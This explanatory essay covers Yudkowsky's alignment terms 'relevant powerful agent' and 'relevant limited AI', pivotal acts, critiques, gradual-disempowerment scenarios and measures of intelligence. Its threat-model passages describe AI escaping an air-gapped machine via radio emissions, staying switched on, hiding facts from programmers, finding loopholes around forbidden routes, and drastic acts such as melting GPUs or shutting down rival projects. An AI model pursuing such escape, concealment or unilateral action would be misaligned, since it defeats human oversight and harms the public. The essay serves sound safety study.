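# Relevant powerful agents and relevant limited AI: which systems alignment theory is about

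## Where the distinction comes from and what it asks

In AI alignment theory, a relevant powerful agent is an AI system capable enough to change how humanity's encounter with advanced AI turns out, for better or worse. A relevant limited AI is a system that its builders have deliberately restricted to make it safer, but that could still improve that outcome. Both terms come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on the risks of AI. He used the first to sort AI systems and AI safety proposals by whether they matter to that outcome at all. He used the second to describe a kind of system he wanted but did not have.

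### Background

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Suppose a cleaning robot is scored on how much dust it picks up, and it empties its own bag so it can sweep up the same dust again. This raises its score but isn't what its owner wants. The owner of such a robot would notice and change the scoring. Alignment researchers worry about systems whose owners would not notice the problem or could no longer fix it.

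An agent is a system that observes, models the world, predicts the effects of its options, chooses an option based on those predictions, and acts. A driverless car is an agent because it watches the road, predicts where the cyclist ahead will be in two seconds, and steers. A route planner on a phone does not quite fit the definition, because it computes a route but leaves the driving to someone else. People in the field call this kind of system a tool AI.

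Narrow AI is competent in one or a few domains and cannot learn new ones by itself. A chess engine, for example, cannot teach itself chemistry. General AI, or AGI, can learn many domains and connect them. Humans are the uncontroversial example of general intelligence, since a person can learn chess, chemistry and how to run a shop, and can apply lessons from one to another. How far today's language models qualify as AGI depends a good deal on who defines the term.

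Alignment is part of a bigger problem, which Yudkowsky called the value achievement dilemma or simply the larger dilemma. Arbital's *Value achievement dilemma* poses it in its broadest form, as the question of how intelligent life from Earth can realise an acceptable share of the value open to it. The argument is that civilisation has only two stable end states, extinction and superintelligence, and will eventually end up in one of them. If it reaches superintelligence, the goals of the minds in charge will probably stay fixed, so the long-term outcome depends heavily on what those goals are. One can doubt each step and still accept a more modest version of the problem, which is how humanity can get through the arrival of advanced AI without catastrophe.

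The dilemma goes badly if, for example, a careless company builds an AI with the wrong goals and the AI then improves itself faster than anyone can respond. Aligning that AI would help, and so would anything that kept the company from building it. Speaking of a larger dilemma is meant to keep such other remedies in view. Arbital lists one that involves no advanced AI at the start, in which people with enhanced intelligence solve the alignment problem themselves.

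### Two short pages on Arbital

Arbital was a website whose makers hoped it would succeed Wikipedia. They gave up the project in 2017, as the team behind the forum LessWrong recounted in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025). Yudkowsky had by then written about a quarter of a million words for it, mostly on alignment. In February 2025, when the old site barely loaded, the LessWrong team and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, moved its public pages to the LessWrong wiki.

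The distinction comes from two Arbital pages, *Relevant powerful agent* and *Relevant limited AI*. They belong to a body of alignment writing that the LessWrong team dated to roughly 2015 to 2017 in *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* (2025), a reading list of thirty-eight Arbital pages. The list includes neither page, presumably because both are sketches. The last section of *Relevant limited AI*, on further difficulties, contains only a note to fill it in later.

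The page on limited AI seems to have grown out of the page on powerful agents. An early revision of the powerful agents page contained a request to describe a task for a limited AI, with conditions to follow. Yudkowsky cut this to one sentence announcing an open problem, and a longer version of the request appears on the limited AI page. The definition also changed. At first, an agent was irrelevant if the problems it could solve, or the tasks it had permission to perform, made no difference to the overall situation. Under the later wording, an agent could also be irrelevant simply because it was weak.

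*Safety paradigm for advanced agents* contains a rougher version of the same idea. It is an outline of the field that its writer drafted at a research retreat, intending to turn the headings into Arbital pages. Under "Possible escape routes," it lists the hope of finding a cognitively limited task that is fairly safe to carry out at great power and that resolves the larger problem. The outline then complains that newcomers are bad at inventing such tasks because they do not understand which tasks are cognitively limited.

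Yudkowsky was not happy with the word "relevant". His bracketed remark that a better word might be helpful is still there, directly under the definition in *Relevant powerful agent*. He uses the word much more narrowly than ordinary English does, where almost anything can be relevant to AI safety, including a spam filter that somebody studies for its failures. *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, a companion page by Yudkowsky and Bagiński that was still being edited in November 2025, gives the plainest explanation. It describes agents powerful enough to be relevant to "existential outcomes", meaning whether humanity survives and keeps its future.

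### Four contrasts

"Powerful", "relevant", "general" and "unlimited" describe different things about a system, but writers on AI risk often use them as if they marked a single scale.

In this literature, power means cognitive ability, measured by how well a system finds good answers and plans compared with people or with the best that anyone could do. A chess engine on a laptop is very powerful within chess, where it beats every living player. It is also narrow, and it is irrelevant because no outcome on a chessboard bears on the larger dilemma.

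Whether a system is relevant depends on the world around it too. Yudkowsky's test in *Relevant powerful agent* is whether a system has the cognitive power to be a "game-changer" for the larger dilemma. Weakness rules a system out, but so does a trivial job. Yudkowsky's example is an agent with permission to prove or disprove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and permission to do nothing else. Make it as brilliant as you like. It stays irrelevant unless the truth of the conjecture somehow changes the situation with AI. (The verdict assumes that the restriction holds. A brilliant agent that slipped out of it would be relevant after all, in the bad way.)

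Yudkowsky's definition of relevance is slightly inconsistent. He first calls an AI relevant if, supposing it is aligned, we can use it to produce something that solves the larger dilemma, or if it is part of a plan that does so without requiring a miracle. He then widens the definition so that a system is relevant "at all" if its existence can bring about good or bad outcomes. The word by itself is best used in this wider sense, but someone asking for a relevant limited AI wants one that can bring about good outcomes.

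Generality is the range of domains an AI can learn, while limitation is what its builders deliberately hold back. Confusing limitation with narrowness causes the most trouble, since both words suggest a system that does only a little. A chess engine is narrow because it can't learn chemistry, so its builders had no need to prevent it from doing so. A task AGI is a general AI that carries out orders of bounded scope. It could learn almost anything, but its builders try to ensure that it learns and does only what the task requires. An autonomous AGI would instead pursue long-term goals on its own.

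In *Limited AGI*, a short page from February 2017, Yudkowsky argued that this might be safer because an activity of limited scope may need only limited material and cognitive powers. The builders can then aim to avoid running a dangerous search, rather than run it and make sure that it returns the right answer. The outline of the field gives an example, a "mindblind" AI that is strong in physical science and engineering and weak at modelling minds. A system designing a battery does not need to understand its operators' psychology, and without that understanding it will have a hard time manipulating them.

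But Yudkowsky also warned that good limits are harder to find than they seem. A system can often work out a particular ability from more general ones, so leaving a subject out of its training may not stop it from learning that subject. More power is also useful for nearly any task, so a capable planner has a standing reason to acquire it. A limit on a general system therefore needs ongoing maintenance, unlike the narrowness of a chess engine.

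### Six systems as test cases

The usefulness of definitions like these depends on how well they classify particular systems. The table shows how they classify six systems, five of which exist in some form.

| System | Power | Range | Deliberate limits | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | Better than most drivers at finding quick routes | Narrow | None needed | No |
| Chess engine | Superhuman | Narrow | None needed | No |
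| Theorem prover | Varies; superhuman in the thought experiments | Narrow, or general with a narrow job | In the thought experiments, it may output only proofs | Not until someone names a theorem whose truth would matter |
| Protein-design model | Beyond unaided people at its own task | Narrow | Depends on the developer | Disputed |
| Language-model agent | High in many fields, uneven | Broad | Permissions and monitoring, mostly | Disputed, and changing |
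| AI that designs nanotechnology (hypothetical) | Superhuman by assumption | Depends on the design | Depends on the design | Yes |

The first two rows are there as controls. If a definition of "dangerous AI" catches the route planner, something is wrong with the definition.

The theorem prover shows how far safety can be taken at the expense of usefulness. In its extreme form, it is an oracle (an AI that only answers questions) that is allowed only to submit formal proofs to a checker. This is perhaps the easiest powerful AI to contain that anyone has described, but nobody knows what to use it for.

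A language-model agent is a language model inside software that lets it use tools, run commands and work through a task over many steps. The nearest thing Yudkowsky considered was a big neural net, which he judged not relevant because it does not end the world one way or another. He wrote that before such networks could operate a computer, but we can check whether his reason holds for each new system.

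The last row comes from Arbital, where it is the only positive example of a relevant agent. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that solves the inverse protein folding problem (finding a sequence of amino acids that will fold into a chosen shape), works up from there to nanotechnology, and shuts down other AI projects, all in a way that its programmers can reasonably know to be safe enough to authorise. He later gave a more vivid version, which the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes, in which the AI builds self-replicating nanosystems and uses them only to melt all GPUs, the chips that modern AI runs on. He offers it to illustrate sufficient power and says it is not the easiest such act to align.

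Models that propose amino-acid sequences for a given shape already exist, so narrow systems can do part of the first step taken by the hypothetical AI in this example. They cannot turn the proteins into working machines or use those machines to affect other people's AI projects. If a human team did the rest, the narrow model might be relevant as part of their plan, but no single system in the story would be a relevant powerful agent. Arbital also lists engineered viruses among the ways civilisation might end in disaster, and a person who used a design model to make one would not need an AI agent.

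### What the distinction is for

The distinction serves two purposes, which the Arbital pages do not always separate. The first is to settle which AI systems need alignment theory. In *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) put the threshold at the point where we have to think about a system in a qualitatively different way from how we think about robotic cars. In his example, we do not need to worry that an AI will try to stop us from pressing its off-switch until it knows that the switch exists and that pressing it would keep the AI from achieving its other goals. A chess engine knows neither, because it models only the chessboard.

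The other purpose is to identify which systems could resolve the larger dilemma. According to *Value achievement dilemma*, anyone who proposes an alternative to full alignment must show that it is easier or safer than the easiest form of the alignment problem that would still be sufficient, and that its success would open a clear path to victory. A plan to build only harmless question-answerers may meet the first condition, but it fails the second because other people will go on building other systems.

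Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* combines the two purposes in its definition of "sufficiently advanced" AIs, the subjects of alignment theory. These AIs are potent enough to make special safety methods necessary and to be decisive in the large-scale course of events. The same abilities will often bring a system to both thresholds, but not always. A narrow model with no notion of an off-switch could be used to design a virus that is decisive, and an agent that keeps a small firm's accounts might have some reason to avoid replacement but no means of altering history.

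The connection matters because of a difficulty Yudkowsky described in *Relevant powerful agent*. Many safety proposals restrict the AI so severely that it can no longer do anything about the larger dilemma, while proposals with enough impact to resolve it tend to run into all the usual problems of advanced safety, especially when the AI has to work in the open-ended real world. A relevant limited AI would have to fall between these extremes. The more recent essay *Bounded AI might be viable* describes this middle range as a "Goldilocks Zone" of capabilities, above the level that delivers a large part of the benefits of superintelligence and below the level at which control is lost. Describing the zone does not show that any AI could fall within it, and Yudkowsky leaves that question open.

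How wide the gap must be is disputed. In the comments under *Relevant limited AI*, one reader objected that the page set the bar too low. The reader argued that a safe AI that costs ten times as much as an unsafe one for the same work may be useful, but people will deploy the cheaper system unless they coordinate very well. The reader therefore wanted safe systems that act in the world nearly as effectively as any unsafe system built on the same technology. The disagreement depends on the speed of AI progress. If one project pulls far ahead of the rest in a short time, a clumsy and expensive safe system might still act before any rival exists. If progress is gradual and many developers stay level, a safe system that costs ten times as much can't compete. The page's editor conceded that the definition of "relevant and limited" depends on this and promised to note it on the page, but has not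 yet done so.

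## What makes a system relevant

Besides ability and a job that matters, a relevant system needs somebody who can explain how its output would improve the larger dilemma. The oracle that may output only proofs fails this condition for now, and so does an AI that gives only yes-or-no answers about mathematics. The oracle could become relevant without any change to the machine if someone thought of the right theorem to prove. But on Arbital, Yudkowsky said its builders should not count on this. He used the term "hail Mary" step, meaning a desperate gamble, for building the machine and hoping that someone else will find a use for it.

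These conditions are much looser for harm, because a system can cause a catastrophe even if nobody has permitted it or worked out beforehand how it would happen. A system may therefore be dangerous enough to be relevant long before it could serve as a remedy.

All of this relies on the idea of a "game-changer", which the definition of relevance leaves vague. Arbital's *Pivotal act* is more precise.

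### Pivotal acts

A pivotal act is an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice, it settles the larger dilemma in humanity's favour or makes that drastically more likely. An existential catastrophe makes a large negative difference over the same span. Yudkowsky called events of either kind "astronomically significant". The table gives some of his examples.

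| Kind of event | Examples |
|---|---|
| Pivotal act | Enhancing human intelligence until the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than anyone unenhanced; using a limited AI to prevent all hostile superintelligences |
| Existential catastrophe | An unaligned AI takes over the universe; a very detailed brain scan reveals the brain's algorithms and quickly leads to unaligned brain-like AI |
| Borderline | A world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies; a widely used gene therapy that gives everyone an IQ of at least 120 |
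| Not astronomically significant | Curing cancer; proving the Riemann hypothesis; making a billion dollars on the stock market |

Curing cancer is in the bottom row because it would not change the alignment problem. The classification does not depend on how much good something does in the ordinary sense.

Until November 2021, "pivotal" also covered catastrophes. An editor then changed the page, with Yudkowsky's agreement, because the old usage made simple questions ambiguous. For example, how hard it is to bring about a pivotal event depends heavily on whether destroying the world counts, since that is probably much easier than saving it. The new usage also helps distinguish the two senses of relevance. A relevant powerful agent can cause an astronomically significant event, good or bad, while a relevant limited AI must be able to carry out a pivotal act.

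### Why the definition is guarded

Yudkowsky called "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning that people should not stretch it to cover doubtful cases. A short companion page, *guarded definition*, explains the idea with an imaginary researcher, Alice, who watches people buy food in supermarkets. She argues that people are part of nature, so their choices are natural selection, and a programme on evolutionary biology ought to fund her. Her colleague Bob then starts saying "ecologically natural selection" when he means only things like birds breeding in the wild. It would be unusually rude of Alice to claim that supermarkets are an example of that too. (One LessWrong commenter retorted that a writer can't make something rude just by declaring it so.)

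The guard addresses a worry about where money and effort go. Suppose a funder who fears that AI will wipe out humanity offers grants for "AI safety". Researchers may be tempted to write papers they know they can finish, such as one on robotic cars and truckers' jobs. An applicant could argue that unemployment slows economic growth, which makes countries more hostile to each other, which makes it harder to prevent an AI arms race. Each step might be true, but truckers' jobs are one of very many influences on world growth, so the effect on an arms race is likely to be tiny.

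Yudkowsky wanted to exclude this pattern, in which somebody defends a project as one of many inputs to a large pool. Mathematics is another such pool. A theorem-proving machine would help mathematics, and mathematics can help alignment research, but the machine would probably have little effect on alignment compared with everything else mathematicians do.

He contrasted this with an AI that cannot model human minds in any detail but can build a device for scanning brains. Its operators use it to upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, so they do about 27 years of work in a day. The upload counts as pivotal even if they fail to solve the alignment problem, because it would not have happened without the AI and because the researchers would no longer be racing the rest of the world at equal speed.

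The pool argument is a good check on exaggeration, but its strength depends on the size of the pool. Alignment research is a much smaller pool than mathematics, so a modest contribution to it is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody would need this kind of reasoning if we could reliably quantify each project's effect on the final outcome.

### The deck of cards

Yudkowsky argued that building a voice assistant does not prevent someone from building a general AI later. He was replying to the argument that companies will build voice assistants rather than general AI because assistants are what consumers want. He compared AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which a few aces stand for superintelligences and the many other cards stand for lesser AI systems and other events. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a catastrophe. The dealing continues until an ace turns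 up or some other card stops the game.

Yudkowsky did not say how common aces are, but suppose each card has a 10% chance of being an ace and each ace has a 10% chance of being red. The first ace then turns up on the tenth card on average, and the chance of winning is 10%. Dealing the cards more slowly or halving the share of aces to 5% makes the game last longer on average, but the chance of winning stays at 10%. A card that raises the red share of the remaining aces to 90% raises the chance of winning to 90%. Yudkowsky counted such a card as pivotal. He would not count one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, although he called it highly desirable.

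This argument assumes the red share stays the same until a pivotal act changes it, but people may learn something about alignment while the cards are being dealt. Suppose the red share is 10% on the first card and rises by one percentage point with each card. If a tenth of the cards are aces, nine other cards come before the first ace on average, so the chance of winning is about 19%. If a twentieth are aces, nineteen other cards come first on average, and the chance is about 29%.

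If the share of aces is *p* and the red share starts at *r* and rises by *g* per card, the chance of winning is *r* + *g*(1/*p* − 1), as long as the red share is very unlikely to reach 100% before the first ace.

| Share of aces | Red share | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Stays at 10% | 10% |
| 5% | Stays at 10% | 10% |
| 10% | Stays at 90% | 90% |
| 10% | Starts at 10%, rises one point per card | About 19% |
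| 5% | Starts at 10%, rises one point per card | About 29% |
| 10% | Starts at 10%, rises two points per card | About 28% |

Small contributions now count as well. A project that speeds up the rise from 1 point per card to 1.1 adds only about 0.9 percentage points to the chance of winning, too little to be pivotal. Ten such projects together raise the chance from 19% to 28%, nearly as much as halving the share of aces. Very small changes still do very little. For example, cutting the share of aces from 10% to 9.9% adds about 0.1 percentage points.

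Delay could also hurt. If the red share falls over time, perhaps because more careless developers join the race, it is better for the ace to come early. People who defend the narrow use of "pivotal act" make the related point that a delay of a few years is pivotal only if someone has a second plan that uses those years. If that plan needs six years to work, a six-year delay is enough.

Another assumption is that the first superintelligence settles the outcome. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a future in which each AI does what its owner intends, but nobody carries out a pivotal act. More and more people then have AIs that can improve themselves, until one person causes a disaster. If ten superintelligences arrive one after another and a single bad one is enough for disaster, even a 90% chance that each is good gives only a 35% chance of avoiding disaster (0.9¹⁰). This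 strengthens the case for an act that prevents more superintelligences from being built. According to the essay, whoever controls the first self-improving AI probably wouldn't have the nerve to do this, and a government that tried might set off a nuclear war.

### Heroic acts and ordinary safety

Some researchers would rather drop the term "pivotal act". One critic on LessWrong complained that it artificially divides a continuous range of actions and encourages people to think up heroic actions. Complex systems mostly become safe in other ways. A nuclear power plant, for example, is safe because many layers of protection keep a failure from spreading. An armed squad could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting down the reactor, but no one would design a nuclear safety programme around such raids.

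The critic also noticed that one sharp division tends to lead to others. Once people have divided acts into pivotal and non-pivotal, they divide AI systems into strong ones that can perform pivotal acts and weak ones that can't. They then judge safety methods by whether they work on the strong systems. The division between relevant and irrelevant systems is of this kind, so it is artificial if the division between pivotal and non-pivotal acts is.

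A defender of the term "pivotal act" argued that we can't tell from a general rule about complex systems whether AI is an exception to it. The defender added that if AGI destroys the world by default and no gradual process prevents this, someone has to do something drastic. Another commenter defended the term more mildly, arguing that many plans sound somewhat helpful but wouldn't end the danger even if people carried out all of them, and that asking for a pivotal act makes this gap visible.

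The two sides disagree about how likely catastrophe is by default and whether many small changes can prevent it. The critic expected developers to work harder on alignment as their systems become more powerful, because aligned systems are more useful. The nuclear comparison helps only up to a point. Engineers improved reactor safety partly by studying accidents, which they could do because people survived them. If we can also survive AI failures and learn from them, layers of ordinary protection could provide most of the safety we need.

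Heroic acts are also politically worrying because, according to *ai safety endgame stories*, most stories in which one actor has a clear and simple effect on the outcome involve that actor seeking power. The essay therefore recommends that most actors try to delay catastrophe rather than prevent it completely. The calculation with the rising red share supports this advice, but only if people use the extra time well.

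### Pivotal processes

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) agreed that humanity may need a large change of course, but objected to having one person, institution or AI system make the whole change. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices uses electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. This would be a pivotal act if a single institution imposed it on the world, but Critch would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies each built parts of it.

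He argued that a process is safer because it can happen piece by piece. A laboratory that plans to burn all the world's GPUs will frighten its rivals, who may hurry to build their own AI first. It must also hire people willing to destroy other companies' property and ignore national borders, and its managers can't be sure those people won't turn on them.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the immune system only sounded less frightening than burning GPUs because Critch had left it vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. Other commenters pointed out that monitoring on this scale needs complicated software, which a sufficiently capable AI could hack, and that a false alarm might mean firing a weapon into another country. Critch had asked readers to assume for the sake of argument that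 the system would work, so these objections don't refute his general point. But his case still needs at least one process that would work, and he admitted that this one lacked a lot of detail.

"Safer" is also ambiguous. A laboratory that refuses to do anything drastic is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but its refusal doesn't make a disaster less likely overall. One commenter compared this to the early months of COVID-19, when the American drug regulator blocked new tests. This reduced the risk of harm from the tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm.

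Pivotal processes fit the definition of relevance fairly well, since Yudkowsky allowed a system to be relevant as part of a larger plan. A program that detects rogue AI would not change the game by itself, but the immune system would fail without it. Mathematicians, by contrast, could do without one more contribution to mathematics. Relevance depends on whether a plan exists and how badly it needs the system, not on whether a single agent carries it out.

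### How much time an act buys

Even a successful pivotal act might leave people in a hurry. One LessWrong writer described a scenario in which a limited AI permanently shuts down all competing projects, so no rival can build a dangerous AI first. The people in charge still have to launch a more powerful successor soon, for example because the coalition that authorised the first AI is about to fall apart. With little time to decide what the successor should aim for, they may choose a goal with an unnoticed flaw. In the scenario, such a goal leads humanity to die out peacefully over a few dozen generations.

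Another commenter objected that an act isn't pivotal unless it buys ample time. But a pivotal act only has to improve the odds drastically. Yudkowsky counted uploading the researchers as pivotal even though they might not solve the alignment problem. The scenario is still a problem for anyone who wants to build a relevant limited AI, because whether the AI improves the odds enough depends partly on what people do after it finishes its job, which its builders can't know in advance.

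### Many small systems

A catastrophe might not come from any single system. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause one. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until another shock causes an irreversible collapse.

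Kasirzadeh illustrated the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments are too busy with their own crises to work together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

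This looks a lot like the grant applicant's chain from unemployment to an arms race, which Yudkowsky's guard excludes. But the guard is about the effect of one more contribution, while Kasirzadeh was concerned with the combined effect of all the disruptions. A single paper on truckers' jobs may be worth very little even if mass unemployment turns out to contribute to a catastrophe.

The scenario shows how such a collapse might happen but not how likely it is, and Kasirzadeh called for simulations to test the hypothesis. The least convincing claim is that society could not recover, since past civilisations have collapsed without the end of humanity. Kasirzadeh replied that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of disruption during COVID-19 showed, but this is evidence that shocks travel fast, not that the damage is permanent. The cyberattack also fits the scenario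 awkwardly, because an AI that could black out three continents might count as relevant by itself.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how catastrophe could happen without a sudden collapse. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. If AI systems can do almost all work better and more cheaply, most people lose their wages and much of their influence as customers. A government that gets its money by taxing AI profits has less reason to do what its citizens want.

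Governments could step in, but the companies that profit from AI can use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions lose business to companies that don't. The result might look like prosperity for a while, with rapid growth and a basic income for everyone, while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. In a worse version, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford necessities.

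None of these AI systems has to seek power, and each may do exactly what its owner intends. Kulveit and colleagues therefore concluded that aligning individual systems is not enough. Limited AI could lead to catastrophe before any powerful agent appears.

Someone who accepts the card argument can reply that AI systems good enough to replace people at almost everything are close to being aces themselves, so a superintelligence would probably arrive before the slow decline went very far. Whether it would depends on how quickly AI improves once it reaches human level. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes both gradual accounts for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. This criticism matters more for Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which requires AI that can do almost everything people do, than for Kasirzadeh's scenario, which requires only widespread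 AI that is much less capable.

If either account is right, testing systems for relevance only one at a time is a mistake. An AI that keeps a small firm's accounts is irrelevant on its own, but millions of such systems could together take away people's jobs and power. Most of the remedies would also lie outside the systems. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual loss of control as an unintended effect of many AI systems together, to be managed in large part through how society adopts AI and provides for people who have lost their jobs.

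## What makes a system powerful

To be a relevant powerful agent, a system needs the ability to do a job as well as permission to do it. A spreadsheet with permission to run the world economy would not qualify, because it could only add up figures.

Ability varies in level, which is how well a system does something, and in breadth, which is how many kinds of things it can do. A chess engine plays at a very high level but can do almost nothing else. A ten-year-old child can hold a conversation, learn a card game and find the way home from school, but does none of these better than most adults. People often use the phrase "human-level AI" to mean general AI, which confuses level with breadth. *Relative ability*, a page on the LessWrong wiki, advises against the phrase. Narrow programs have reached or passed the human level in many fields without becoming general, and we can imagine a general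 intelligence that is worse than a human at learning new things.

### Abilities that create new problems

Yudkowsky's *Advanced agent properties*, on Arbital, lists abilities that each bring new alignment problems, rather than measuring power with a single score. Some of these abilities matter regardless of how good people are at them. The table gives the main abilities.

| Ability | What it allows | Problem it brings |
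|---|---|---|
| Planning across domains | Choosing actions for their predicted effects, using knowledge from several fields | When the builders forbid one bad route to a goal, the system may find the closest route they forgot |
| Strategic awareness | Modelling itself as a program on hardware that people can switch off | A reason to stay switched on |
| Learning new domains | Picking up skills that nobody built in | The system may gain other abilities in this table without its builders intending it |
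| Modelling other minds | Predicting what its programmers will do | A reason to hide facts from them |
| Programming | Writing software, including AI software | Possible self-improvement, and better ways to hide information |
| Growth after testing | Doing much more than it could when its builders checked it | The checks may no longer apply |
| Decisive engineering | Building machinery that quickly copies itself, or mastering biology | Great power, even in a system that is weak at everything else |

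The cleaning robot that sweeps up the same dust twice illustrates the problem in the first row. Its owner can forbid that, but if the robot plans well, it may then raise its score by knocking over a flowerpot and, once that is forbidden too, by leaving the door open on a windy day. A robot that knows only about dust has few such options, so its owner may manage to forbid them all, but a planner that also knows about plants, weather and the neighbours' building work has too many for anyone to list.

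Builders may need to have solved a problem by the time the first system with the relevant ability exists, so Yudkowsky did not mean these thresholds as signals to start work. A company that starts thinking about the off-switch only when its AI shows strategic awareness has probably started too late.

He also didn't define "advanced" exactly, partly to avoid arguments about words. If a program is building a Dyson sphere (a structure around a star that captures its energy), it doesn't matter whether a philosopher would call the program intelligent.

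### The bee and the beaver

Yudkowsky comes closest to a short definition of a powerful agent when he describes one that can plan across domains in the real world. In his example, bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can study a hive and work out that a honeycomb structure would strengthen a dam. He thought the narrow AIs of the time were limited in the same way. They could play chess or Go, or learn a variety of Atari games, but they couldn't connect their knowledge of one field with their knowledge of another.

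His example of what a system could do with such connections is escaping from a computer that isn't on a network. The AI would have to know that the way it reads its own memory chips can produce radio signals, that some signals imitate a mobile phone, that phones connect to the internet, and that it could run on other computers there. It would also need to know that people would try to stop it if they noticed. Each of these facts belongs to a different field and is of little use without the others.

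A language model that can explain memory chips, phones and the internet has much of the knowledge that Yudkowsky's narrow AIs lacked. But knowing these facts is easier than carrying out a whole escape plan. Yudkowsky thought that a system might roughly understand its situation, including that its programmers can modify it, before it could understand phones or internet security in detail. Such a system would have a reason to escape but no good way to do it.

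### Ability relative to people

Other thresholds depend on how a system compares with the people around it. Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent* gives a scale for performance in a single domain.

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Infrahuman | Worse than most people |
| Par-human | About as good as most people, better in some places and worse in others |
| Weakly superhuman | Better than all people most of the time, and better than most people all the time |
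| Strongly superhuman | Better than everyone by a significant margin |
| Optimal | Impossible to improve on |

A superintelligence is strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, at every cognitive task. The definition includes "or at least optimal" because in some games, such as tic-tac-toe, a person who knows the basic strategy can always force a draw.

The scale leaves out cost. *Superhuman isn't well specified* gives the example of o3, an older OpenAI model. On a set of 100 puzzles, o3 scored 87.5%, while the average person hired online scored about 64%. But o3 tried each puzzle 1,024 times and produced 5.7 billion tokens (word fragments) in total, about 5,700 times the length of *War and Peace*. A person could solve each puzzle for about $5. Whether o3 was superhuman at the puzzles depends on how much its user was willing to spend. Costs tend to fall, so a result like this is better evidence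 of what systems will soon do cheaply than of what they can do widely at the time.

An agent is efficient, in Yudkowsky's sense, if people can't predict its mistakes. You don't know what move a strong chess engine will make, but if you think you see a better move than the one it plays, you are almost certainly wrong. An AI that was efficient at everything could use or anticipate any tactic a person could think of. A safety measure that relies on the AI overlooking something its operators have noticed would then be useless.

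Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* deals with systems whose options people can't survey. Such a system may find a move that nobody considered or, in the stronger case, one that people wouldn't recognise as good even if they saw it in advance. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house could understand a plan to run river water over the walls, but could look at a drawing of an air conditioner and have no idea why it would work, because the relevant physics was unknown. Operators of such a system therefore can't rely on listing every option they want to forbid, or on approving a plan just by reading it.

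### Rich domains

Whether people can survey a system's options depends partly on the domain it acts in. According to *Rich domain*, a domain is rich to the extent that people can't search through all the best strategies and can't use the known rules to prove that some result can't be achieved. Noughts and crosses on paper is at the poor end, followed by chess and Go, then noughts and crosses against a real person, then the human brain, the internet and the whole world.

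A real person makes even a simple game rich because a player can win in so many ways besides playing well. In Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, the example is chess, where a player could annoy the opponent, switch the pieces while the opponent is looking away, bribe the referees, or sabotage the cameras to make it look as if the opponent cheated. This is why Yudkowsky was interested in the oracle that may output only proofs. Its builders try to give it so few options that they can survey them all, and he thought any superintelligence with more complicated options might well be beyond them.

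None of this makes an ordinary chess engine dangerous. It searches only legal moves, so it will never find the bribe, however long it runs. Richness matters when a system's search covers more of the world than its builders realise, and even a simple search can do that. *Rich domain* mentions an old example in which an evolutionary algorithm (a program that improves designs by trial and error) had to produce a clock circuit and did so by turning transistors into a radio. The algorithm contained no information about radios, but it tested designs on real hardware and kept the ones that worked.

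### One number for intelligence

A list of thresholds gives no way to compare two systems that have crossed different ones. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a single measure that combines level and breadth. After comparing psychologists' definitions, they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

An environment here is anything that receives an agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. It could be a maze, a board game or a stock market. Legg and Hutter considered every environment that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward can't exceed 1. The intelligence of an agent π is then

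Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all environments μ. V is the total reward the agent can expect to get in the environment, and K is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A random string of the same length has high complexity because the program has to contain the whole string. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

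The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. People show the same preference when they continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, even though a complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion, scores very low on this measure because it can only play chess, which has little weight because it is complex. A very basic program that remembers which actions led to rewards scores higher, because it does slightly better than chance in a huge number of environments. That seems right for a measure of general intelligence. But the measure treats specialists in simple environments very differently. Suppose there are only three environments, with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

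| Agent | Simplest (1/2) | Middle (1/4) | Most complex (1/8) | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4375 |
| Specialist in the simplest | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Specialist in the most complex | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |

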